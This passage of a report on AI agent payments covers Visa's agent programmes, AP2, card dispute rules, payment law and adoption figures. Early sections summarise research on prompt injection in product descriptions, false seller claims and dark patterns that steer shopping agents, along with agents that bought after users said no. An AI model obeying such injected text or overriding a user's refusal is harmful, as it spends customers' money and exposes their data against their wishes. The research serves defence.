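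Badly written software can also let impostors in. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) examined the sample code for version 0.2.0 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and found 14 vulnerabilities. In a live test, a merchant's server answered a client that had never proved its identity. Three of the 14 are gaps in the specification, which does not enforce checks on email addresses, one-time values or payees. Another three occur only in the Python version of the code. Developers often start from sample code, and shops that take orders through Google's protocol may use AP2, but these findings are not evidence about Visa's own servers.

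### A web page misleads a real agent

An agent has to read product pages written by sellers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text where an AI model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. Even during such an attack, the agent, its signature and the customer's card can all be genuine.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked no irrelevant product first. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In ten further trials they acted as a dishonest user and twice got the agent to expose another person's data. AP2's signatures remained valid in all of these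 trials.

Ten trials of one request make a small test. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, from September 2026, reports a much larger one on an unmodified copy of AP2's sample system. The researchers tried three attacks through product descriptions:

- **Another user's payment details:** the agent fetched them in 90% of 50 trials.
- **A corrupted cart:** the agent added an item, changed a price or produced a wrong total in 56% of 50 trials.
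- **A dearer product:** the agent recommended it over a cheaper match in 73.3% of 90 trials.

The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the first two attacks and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the third. The rates come from the last of several rounds of rewording, so they reflect how often a persistent attacker succeeds. In its first round, the attack on payment details succeeded in only 32% of trials.

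Steering the agent to a dearer product needs no hidden instruction. The seller makes a false factual claim, for example about stock, and the agent draws its own conclusion from it. Models differed widely in how often they fell for this:

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
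| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Google's larger models did no better than its small ones. Claude Opus 5 often checked the claim with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, which shows that a model can resist. But a shopper can't easily tell which model an agent uses, let alone how it would do on this test.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted their strongest sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials. But it followed the claim in all twelve trials when it read the same sentence on a web page, which is how a real seller's text would reach an agent.

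Page design can mislead agents too. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web-browsing agents against "dark patterns", designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Without dark patterns, the leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks. Obstruction, which makes the user's preferred choice hard to reach, worked against one type of agent an average of 97% of the time and against another 89% of the time.

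A spending limit stops some of these attacks. The September researchers took corrupted purchases from 27 models and applied two limits that AP2 supports, a list of approved payees and a maximum amount:

| What the attack did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money to another payee | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price stopped all of them |
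| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The maximum stopped none |
| Switched to a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them; a generous one didn't |

Visa's limit should work much like the maximum amount. If the customer had set $500 for the $349 product, the inflated price would be within the limit. Visa has no clear equivalent of the payee list, because its mandate has only a "preferred" merchant. Visa compares the payment with the agent's request for a credential, but a misled agent would name the wrong shop in that request.

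The researchers propose comparing the cart with what the shop displayed, which stops forged carts. This check correctly accepted all 68 carts they tested from successful steering attacks, because each contained a real product at its listed price. For those cases, they suggest asking the customer to confirm any spending that the instruction didn't approve. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026), a broader analysis of AP2, similarly concludes that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read.

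A fraudulent seller could take the full $150 limit and send nothing. If an honest-looking shop steers the agent from $80 shoes to $129 shoes, the customer loses $49 plus tax and may never notice. The loss could exceed $150 if Visa applies the limit to each request separately and the agent buys again.

### A real agent buys the wrong thing

Agents also sometimes choose badly when nobody interferes. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products. The newest models tested almost always followed a simple instruction about budget, colour or brand, but they did worse without one. When one product differed from the others only by a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude 4.0 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time.

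Position on the page had a large effect. Allouah and colleagues gave each product *j* a score *U<sub>j</sub>*, based on its price, rating, number of reviews, labels and position, and modelled the chance that the agent picks it as

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*)

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the model was 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Position effects also persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data, so ordering through a protocol wouldn't necessarily remove them.

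These models date from 2025, and newer releases made fewer errors on the basic tests, so today's agents probably do better. Updates can also change an agent's behavior without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model tended to choose from the top row instead of the bottom.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared four ways for agents to use web shops and found that carts and checkouts rarely failed. More often, agents bought the wrong variant of a product. When agents chose unsuitable products, about a quarter of the errors involved a specific requirement, such as memory size. Agents also sometimes treated "less than" as "equal to", which is worrying for anyone who sets a price limit.

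*ShopSimulator* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the errors in Claude 4 Sonnet's failed shopping tasks. Of the errors made at the moment of purchase, nearly 80% came from buying without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly said no. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-35B reached the shopper's goal most often, in 66% of trials, and about one in nine items in its final carts didn't belong there.

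Visa's token, agent signature and fraud model could all work perfectly during such a mistaken purchase. The customer's approval is the control most likely to catch the mistake, if the agent asks for it and the customer reads the request. Otherwise the mistake can cost the customer up to $150, although they may recover most of that by returning the goods.

### How a card dispute assigns the loss

A cardholder who objects to a charge complains to the issuer, which chooses a dispute category and may credit the account. The acquirer then takes the money back from the merchant, unless the merchant wins the dispute with evidence. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains how this applies to agents. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its account of the rules is unusually detailed.

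| Cardholder's claim | Visa category | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't authorise this", with a token and authentication through a network's agent programme | 10.4, fraud | The issuer |
| "I didn't authorise this", with card details entered at checkout and no authentication | 10.4, fraud | The merchant |
| "This isn't what I ordered" | 13.3, not as described | The merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the instruction and the listing |

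The first two rows differ in the liability shift, where the issuer takes over the loss from fraud because it accepted the proof of identity. A passkey check can qualify a payment for the shift but doesn't guarantee it. The shift covers only fraud claims, so even a successful passkey check doesn't protect the shop from a complaint about the goods.

Older fraud checks work poorly with AI agents. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, issuers using 3-D Secure look at up to 150 pieces of data, including typing rhythm and location. Many of these look suspicious when an agent is running in a data centre. The issuer then asks for a code or fingerprint that the agent can't supply, and the payment fails. If the merchant instead sells without authentication, it bears the risk of fraud.

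None of these rules makes the agent's company pay, even when its software caused the mistake, because it isn't the seller. Similarly, under the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI may share its records of a purchase but doesn't fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

### What Visa changed in 2026

Visa added rules for agents' payments in April 2026. FBT Gibbons notes that they require identity checks and the use of the token issued for the agent, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still don't mention agents. Chargeflow sets out the fuller version in Visa's rulebook of 24 October:

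- The cardholder must consent and pass an identity check before the agent stores a card or acts on an instruction, and the instruction must have an expiry date.
- The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set.
- An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days.
- Repeat purchases need the cardholder's consent.
- The cardholder is responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does.

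The last of these, rule 4.1.23.10, matters most for liability. Chargeflow explains that the rule treats an agent's payment as if the cardholder had made it. A customer who says "my agent did it, not me" therefore has a weak fraud claim. Visa can disqualify a provider from its programme, but that doesn't refund the customer.

Visa didn't create a separate dispute procedure for agents or explain how an issuer should weigh the new rule in a particular case. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* also found no category for agents in Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026. The existing process checks whether the cardholder authorised the payment. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that it doesn't yet collect evidence of what the user asked for or how the agent interpreted it. On 1 April Visa (2026) announced six dispute tools, some of which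 use AI. They are meant to make disputes cheaper and don't change who pays.

### US law on debit and credit cards

A customer's legal rights depend on the kind of card, and a network's rules can't take them away. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to Goodwin, if a customer gives an agent the means to pay, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even when it exceeds what the customer intended. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The customer probably can't call that payment unauthorised, because the agent had permission to use the account.

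Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes a payment by an agent that exceeded the customer's instructions. But the customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin warns that this gives people who dislike the agent's choice a reason to describe it as a delivery problem. The issuer must investigate, and the merchant usually bears the loss if the customer wins.

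Regulators haven't yet applied these definitions to AI agents, so courts could read them differently. It is even less clear how a dispute between the customer and the agent's company would be resolved. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) also lists the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. That law covers errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it is a poor fit when the customer's own agent makes the error.

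### European and British rules

In Europe, the argument is more likely to centre on whether the payer consented to this particular payment. Strong Customer Authentication normally requires two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, it also ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. That works well for a $145.64 purchase at a known shoe shop but badly when an agent will choose the shop next week, because nobody yet knows the payee or the final price.

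In Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, lawyers at Pinsent Masons say existing rules are a poor fit for agents that make several payments on their own, and they expect new rules on consent and liability. For current UK law, they point to three parts of the Payment Services Regulations 2017: how a payer gives consent, the payer's duty to follow the issuer's terms, and who bears the loss from unauthorised payments. If the agent exceeds its authority, the customer can argue that they never consented, while the bank can answer that the customer gave the agent access.

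The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. The government has also committed to start revoking the Strong Customer Authentication regulations, so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible requirements. The existing regulations reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the government had published no response by 16 November, according to Chargeflow. The EU has provisionally agreed a new payment services directive and regulation, but neither has replaced the present rules yet.

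The UK's rules on bank transfer fraud are one possible model for sharing losses. When a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, the victim's bank must usually refund them, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the payment company that received the money. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents similarly. That would protect customers better than the present uncertainty, but payment companies could face large bills because agents can pay so quickly.

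### "I asked for one and it bought ten"

Ten pairs of the $129 shoes would cost more than $1,400, so a $150 limit should block the order. The limit is much less useful for a cheaper item. Suppose the customer asks for one pair of $12 running socks and leaves the limit at $150. The agent orders ten pairs:

$120.00 + $9.90 tax + $6.00 shipping = $135.90

One pair would have cost $18.99, so the mistake costs $116.91. Visa requires neither the quantity nor the customer's own words, and its sample instruction leaves the quantity empty, so what the customer can prove depends on what the agent's company recorded.

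| Recorded instruction | What it would prove |
|---|---|
| "One pair of running socks", quantity 1 | The agent went beyond the instruction |
| "Running socks", no quantity | The order fitted the description and the limit, but the right number remains unknown |
| "Running socks", quantity 10, without the customer's words | The agent registered an order for ten, but not that the customer asked for ten |
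| Quantity 10, with the customer's words "one pair" | The agent misread the request |

A passkey signature might not settle the third case, because in the pilot the customer may never have read the instruction. Someone who approved ten pairs in ChatGPT Wallet just before payment would have a much weaker complaint.

The customer's case is strongest when the record clearly says one pair. If the customer paid with a Visa credit card and claims fraud, the issuer can point to the rule that makes cardholders responsible for their agents. The customer can reply that Visa also requires agents to stay within their instructions. Visa hasn't said which side should win. If the issuer accepts the claim, the shop bears the $135.90 loss unless the liability shift applies, in which case the issuer does.

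The customer could instead claim that the order was wrong. The socks match the listing and the shop sent what the agent ordered, so the shop has a good defence, especially if it never saw the instruction. Under Regulation Z, the customer might still argue that they never accepted the other nine pairs. With a debit card, the law would probably treat the whole payment as authorised, so the customer would have to rely on the network's dispute process or the shop's returns policy.

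Other customers have simpler options. In April 2026, American Express announced protection for eligible cardholders whose registered agent makes a mistake, but the announcement doesn't cover how merchants are treated. Shoppers in the UK and EU can usually cancel an online order within 14 days, so they could send the socks back without proving anything about the agent.

The recorded instruction is most useful as evidence against the agent's company, because it shows whose software made the mistake. But that company also writes the record, and it has little reason to fill in optional fields that could be used against it. Visa said in 2025 that the data it receives about agents' purchases would help manage disputes. The data would help in a case like this one only if the company had to record the quantity and the customer's own words.

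### Pressure to change the rules

Merchants have reason to object to the present arrangement. Goodwin notes that large merchants can make the agent's company accept the risk by contract, but small ones usually can't. Disputes also count towards a merchant's record with the card networks. In the US and several other regions, Visa's monitoring programme applies once a merchant's fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and 1.5% of its online Visa sales. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, agents place 20% of a shop's orders and customers dispute 6% of those. If they dispute 0.6% of the rest, the shop's overall rate is 1.68%, above the 1.5% threshold, even though its other customers are as satisfied as before.

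Chargebacks911, another dispute company, warns that the existing dispute process assumes a person made the decision to buy, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay considers the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent company largely unresolved for anything beyond plain fraud. Worldpay also reports that EMVCo now has a task force on agents' payments. Even with a common standard, who bears the loss would still depend on the card networks and the law.

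Regulators have so far relied mostly on existing law. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government, in its plan for AI in financial services, names uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a barrier to adoption. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau hasn't directly addressed payments in which an agent had permission but bought the wrong thing.

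Consumers are wary too. In a poll for Visa in May 2026, 23% of Americans said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and 61% said they would if Visa secured the transaction. Visa paid for the poll and sells that security, so the second figure deserves some caution. In advice to banks, Visa's consultants list "liability frameworks" for purchases with no human present among the things the industry still needs.

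## How much it is used so far

As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that Connect had left its pilot. The figures Visa gives investors on payments by agents cover Visa Intelligent Commerce as a whole, so they don't show how many businesses use Connect or how many purchases go through it.

### Is Connect still a pilot?

At launch, Visa expected Connect to be generally available by June, according to Axios' *Visa unveils AI agent payment platform* (2026). TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments* mentioned only a broader rollout during the year. On 5 June, McKee still described a pilot, with wider availability planned "throughout 2026". That wording suggests a gradual release, so Visa may have missed its June date or admitted more customers without announcing it.

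On Visa's earnings call of 28 July, McInerney listed recent work on agents, including Agent Score and the directory, but didn't mention Connect in his prepared remarks. He did give a pilot date and a release year for a new card-processing service. Connect's omission is weak evidence that it was still in its pilot, because an executive summarizing a quarter has to leave out most products.

McKee names eight pilot partners: the seven Visa named in April, plus Replit, which makes tools for writing software with AI. The clearest documented use is still Aldar's plan for recurring bills, which suit an early test because the payee stays the same and the customer knows roughly what to expect.

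McKee gives no results from any of the eight. The most useful results would be how often issuers approve the agents' payments and how often customers dispute them, compared with the same merchant's ordinary sales.

Other companies work directly with Visa Intelligent Commerce, as the blockchain company Alchemy did in June when it integrated its card for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Alchemy Teams With Visa on AI Agent Payment Stack* (2026). This is evidence of interest in Visa's tokens for agents, but not of demand for Connect.

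### Partner counts for Visa Intelligent Commerce

McInerney gave the first two of these figures in January, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Soar as Payments Hyperscaler Eyes Agentic Commerce* (2026). The October figures come from PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 100 | Partners "engaged" with Visa Intelligent Commerce |
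| January 2026 | Over 30 | Partners building in Visa's test environment |
| October 2026 | Nearly 50 | AI partners in production |
| "Coming months" | Nearly 100 | Visa's expectation that the October number will double |

More partners were live in October than had been building in January, which is real progress. But a startup with ten customers counts as much as OpenAI, and a partner can be live while hardly anyone uses its agent to pay. The first and last rows both show 100 partners, but the standard for being counted was much lower in the first, because "engaged" could mean little more than talks with Visa.

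### How many purchases agents make

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in fiscal 2026, up 9%, but didn't disclose how many came from agents. McInerney told investors in October that "it all remains very small" next to the rest of Visa's business. He was talking about the next four quarters, so Visa evidently doesn't expect agents to make much difference before the end of September 2027.

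Visa handles so many payments that "very small" could mean anything from a few thousand test purchases to one payment in 10,000, which would be about 28 million a year.

The best-known estimate for the whole market is that agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. Hobart-Williams reports that Mastercard cited it in July, although Mastercard dates the issue of its publication containing the figures to May. The footnote for the estimate in Mastercard's *Encoding trust* leads to "Agentic Commerce Adoption Benchmarks 2026", apparently by a company called Presenc AI. Mastercard doesn't define "agent-mediated" or explain how the figures were measured.

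The definition matters a great deal. Suppose a customer buys the $129 running shoes with an AI's help in one of three ways:

- The AI recommends the shoes, and the customer buys them on the shop's website.
- The agent fills the basket, and the customer approves the payment.
- The agent chooses and pays while the customer is away.

A broad definition of "mediated" would include all three, while a strict one would include only the last. In June, Visa's Rubail Birwadker used an even broader measure. He said that what people learn from language models influences more than one in five transactions (Riley, 2026, *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users*), which is at least 50 times the 0.4% estimate. Both figures could be right, because a customer can ask ChatGPT about shoes and then buy them without an agent.

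If the estimate is roughly right, the average purchase by an agent is about half the size of the average purchase overall, because agents' share of value is half their share of transactions. Both percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from a third to about 70%.

The 0.4% estimate covers only e-commerce, but Visa's 281 billion transactions include payments in shops, so multiplying the two doesn't give the number of Visa payments agents made.

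### Why people shop with AI but rarely let it pay

The most detailed survey is PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which Visa's merchant services business commissioned. The researchers questioned 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Among online shoppers, 48% had used AI while researching their latest purchase. Willingness to delegate fell as the task came closer to payment:

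| What the consumer would let an agent do | Share |
|---|---|
| Search and compare products | 56% |
| Manage loyalty programmes | 51% |
| Start a purchase that the consumer then approves | 44% |
| Use saved payment credentials | 35% |
| Act with full autonomy | 6% |

The simplest explanation is that a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes, while a bad payment costs money and may lead to a dispute. The answers about safeguards support this. When consumers were asked what would make them comfortable with autonomous agents, 40% chose human support if a purchase goes wrong, 37% wanted to approve each purchase, and 33% wanted an easy way to cancel or dispute a purchase. Only 28% chose spending limits, the safeguard that Visa can enforce most precisely. Certification by a trusted network or brand came last, at 22%.

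People also want to control how they pay. For a $300 purchase, 52% wanted no AI involved in choosing the payment method, and another 25% would accept a recommendation they could approve. Visa may welcome this, because customers who choose for themselves are less likely to end up paying by bank transfer.

Comfort with autonomous agents varies widely by country. In the United States, 31% of consumers said no conditions would make them comfortable with such agents, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates. The overall figure is 26%, so American answers must make up most of the total. According to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, the researchers weighted each country's sample to match its adult population.

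PYMNTS Intelligence also reports that 61% of consumers are ready to let agents make purchases today, given the right safeguards and benefits. The question offered 11 conditions, and no more than 22% of consumers chose any one of them. The 61% apparently includes anyone who accepted at least one, so it could include people who would let an agent buy a hard-to-find toy when it comes back into stock but wouldn't let it do the weekly shopping.

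Other surveys show a similar gap:

- In the Harris Poll survey behind the 23% who trust generative AI with payments, 72% had used an AI assistant, according to Visa (2026). The pollsters questioned 2,065 US adults between 26 and 28 May. About half of them answered the payment question for each brand, so it measures trust in a name and not experience of using an agent.
- In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries that Mastercard cites, 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they had set.

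These surveys mostly record what people say they would do, and many respondents have probably never seen an agent pay. Instant Checkout, the discontinued feature for buying inside ChatGPT, is better evidence of what people actually do. Mastercard reports that merchants complained that few of the shoppers who saw an offer bought anything. But customers had to click to approve each purchase, so fear of agents that spend without asking can't explain the feature's failure. People may have preferred the shop's own website, with its photos, reviews and familiar returns policy.

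Use is also low because few merchants are ready for AI agents. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 1,185 merchants and found that 23% could clearly identify traffic from AI, while 15% had structured product data for agents. Of 150 acquirers, 37% offered compliance tools for payments that agents start. An agent may therefore be unable to complete an order even when the customer is happy to delegate it. Connect is meant to solve this problem, so low use today doesn't prove that merchants don't need it.

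### The partnerships with OpenAI and Meta

Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership on 10 June 2026. According to Riley, OpenAI will build Visa's payment tools into its products, and customers will be able to cap spending, limit the types of merchant and require approvals. Visa supplies the tokens, checks for fraud, and handles chargebacks and refunds, though it doesn't necessarily pay for them.

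The companies gave no launch date in June. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November. It leaves the final decision to the customer, as most survey respondents wanted.

Visa and OpenAI are also exploring payments by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex could eventually buy computing power or access to another company's software while it works, within limits set by the user. A programmer who wants a finished app may not care which of two similar services the agent pays for, and so would have less to check than someone whose agent is buying them shoes.

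Visa Intelligent Commerce also powers payments on Facebook and Instagram under the Meta partnership, but McInerney described consumers making these payments and didn't mention agents. A person who taps to pay from an Instagram advertisement may be using Visa's technology for agents without an agent buying anything. Any future total for Visa Intelligent Commerce would need to separate these purchases from those made by agents.

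Both partnerships could bring Visa Intelligent Commerce to a very large number of people, but neither is evidence that merchants use Connect.

### Agentic Ready: tests for banks

An issuer that doesn't recognise an agent's payment may decline it, even if the customer, the agent and the shop did everything correctly. Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets banks look for such problems before many customers run into them. The banks use live cards at real merchants to test enrolment, tokens, authentication and payment approval (Visa, 2026).

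By 29 April the programme was live with more than 20 partners in the UK and the rest of Europe. Visa planned to extend it to more than 85 partners in Asia Pacific and Latin America. Thredd, which processes payments for card issuers, joined in July, according to PYMNTS's *Thredd and Visa Enable AI-Powered Card Payments for EU* (2026). Having a processor take part helps because one change to its systems could prepare several issuers at once.

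These partners are mostly banks and their suppliers, so they shouldn't be added to the nearly 50 AI partners in production. "Live" here can mean only that a bank has made a few controlled purchases, long before it offers the service to its customers. In the same announcement, Visa said live transactions with Visa Intelligent Commerce were already taking place in the United States, but it didn't say how many.

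### Invoices that agents pay alone

On 20 October Visa announced a pilot in which agents pay business invoices without a person authenticating each payment. According to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026), it involves two billing companies:

1. A business customer of BILL gives BILL's agent directions on what to pay and how.
2. The agent receives a token that stands in for the business's payment details.
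3. The agent starts the payment.
4. Billtrust uses Visa's technology to allow the payment to be completed.

Paying invoices could be easier for agents than shopping. If a café owes its coffee supplier $480 a month, software can check the supplier, the amount and the due date against the contract without judging whether the coffee is well rated. Mastercard similarly argues that business payments suit agents because companies already have formal rules about who may spend what.

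The agent still has to tell a real invoice from a fake one. A fraudster who knows about the $480 bill could send a convincing copy with different bank details, or a second invoice for the same delivery. A list of approved suppliers and a check for duplicates would stop much of this fraud, but the news report doesn't describe the pilot's controls.

Hobart-Williams says Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses of agents to catch on commercially. McKee sees the same opportunity for Connect, with agents starting payments directly from invoices and contracts. It's unclear whether BILL and Billtrust use Connect, so their pilot isn't yet evidence that Connect is being used.

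### What the forecasts count

Forecasts for agents' purchases differ by trillions of dollars, partly because they measure different things. Some don't measure money. Mastercard has also forecast that one in ten shoppers will use AI by 2030, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030*. Mastercard presumably means shoppers who let AI buy for them, because nearly half of online shoppers in the PYMNTS survey already use it for research.

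| Figure | What it counts | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Under $8 billion | Global agentic commerce in 2025, estimated by Precedence Research | Nawrocki |
| Up to $1 trillion | Agent-driven transactions in US retail by 2030, forecast by McKinsey | Nawrocki |
| $3 trillion to $5 trillion | "Agent-assisted" consumer spending by 2030 | Mastercard |
| Possibly three times as much | Business spending through agents | Mastercard |
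| 67% of merchants | Those expecting agents to bring at least 5% of their digital sales within two years | PYMNTS Intelligence |

The 125-fold difference between the first two rows is not a reliable measure of growth over five years, because one row covers the world and the other only US retail. They may also use different definitions of an agent's purchase. Nawrocki calls such projections speculative and notes that the larger ones depend on big advances in technology and adoption.

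The merchants' forecast would mean roughly twelvefold growth in two years, from 0.4% of transactions to 5% of sales, if the two measures were equivalent. But merchants may be counting every sale that begins with a question to ChatGPT, in which case some could already be close to 5%.

"Agent-assisted" spending is the least useful measure for judging demand for Connect. If an assistant recommends running shoes and the customer then buys them on the shop's website, the sale could count towards the $3 trillion to $5 trillion. Visa would earn its usual fees if the customer used a Visa card, but the shop wouldn't have needed Connect to make the sale.
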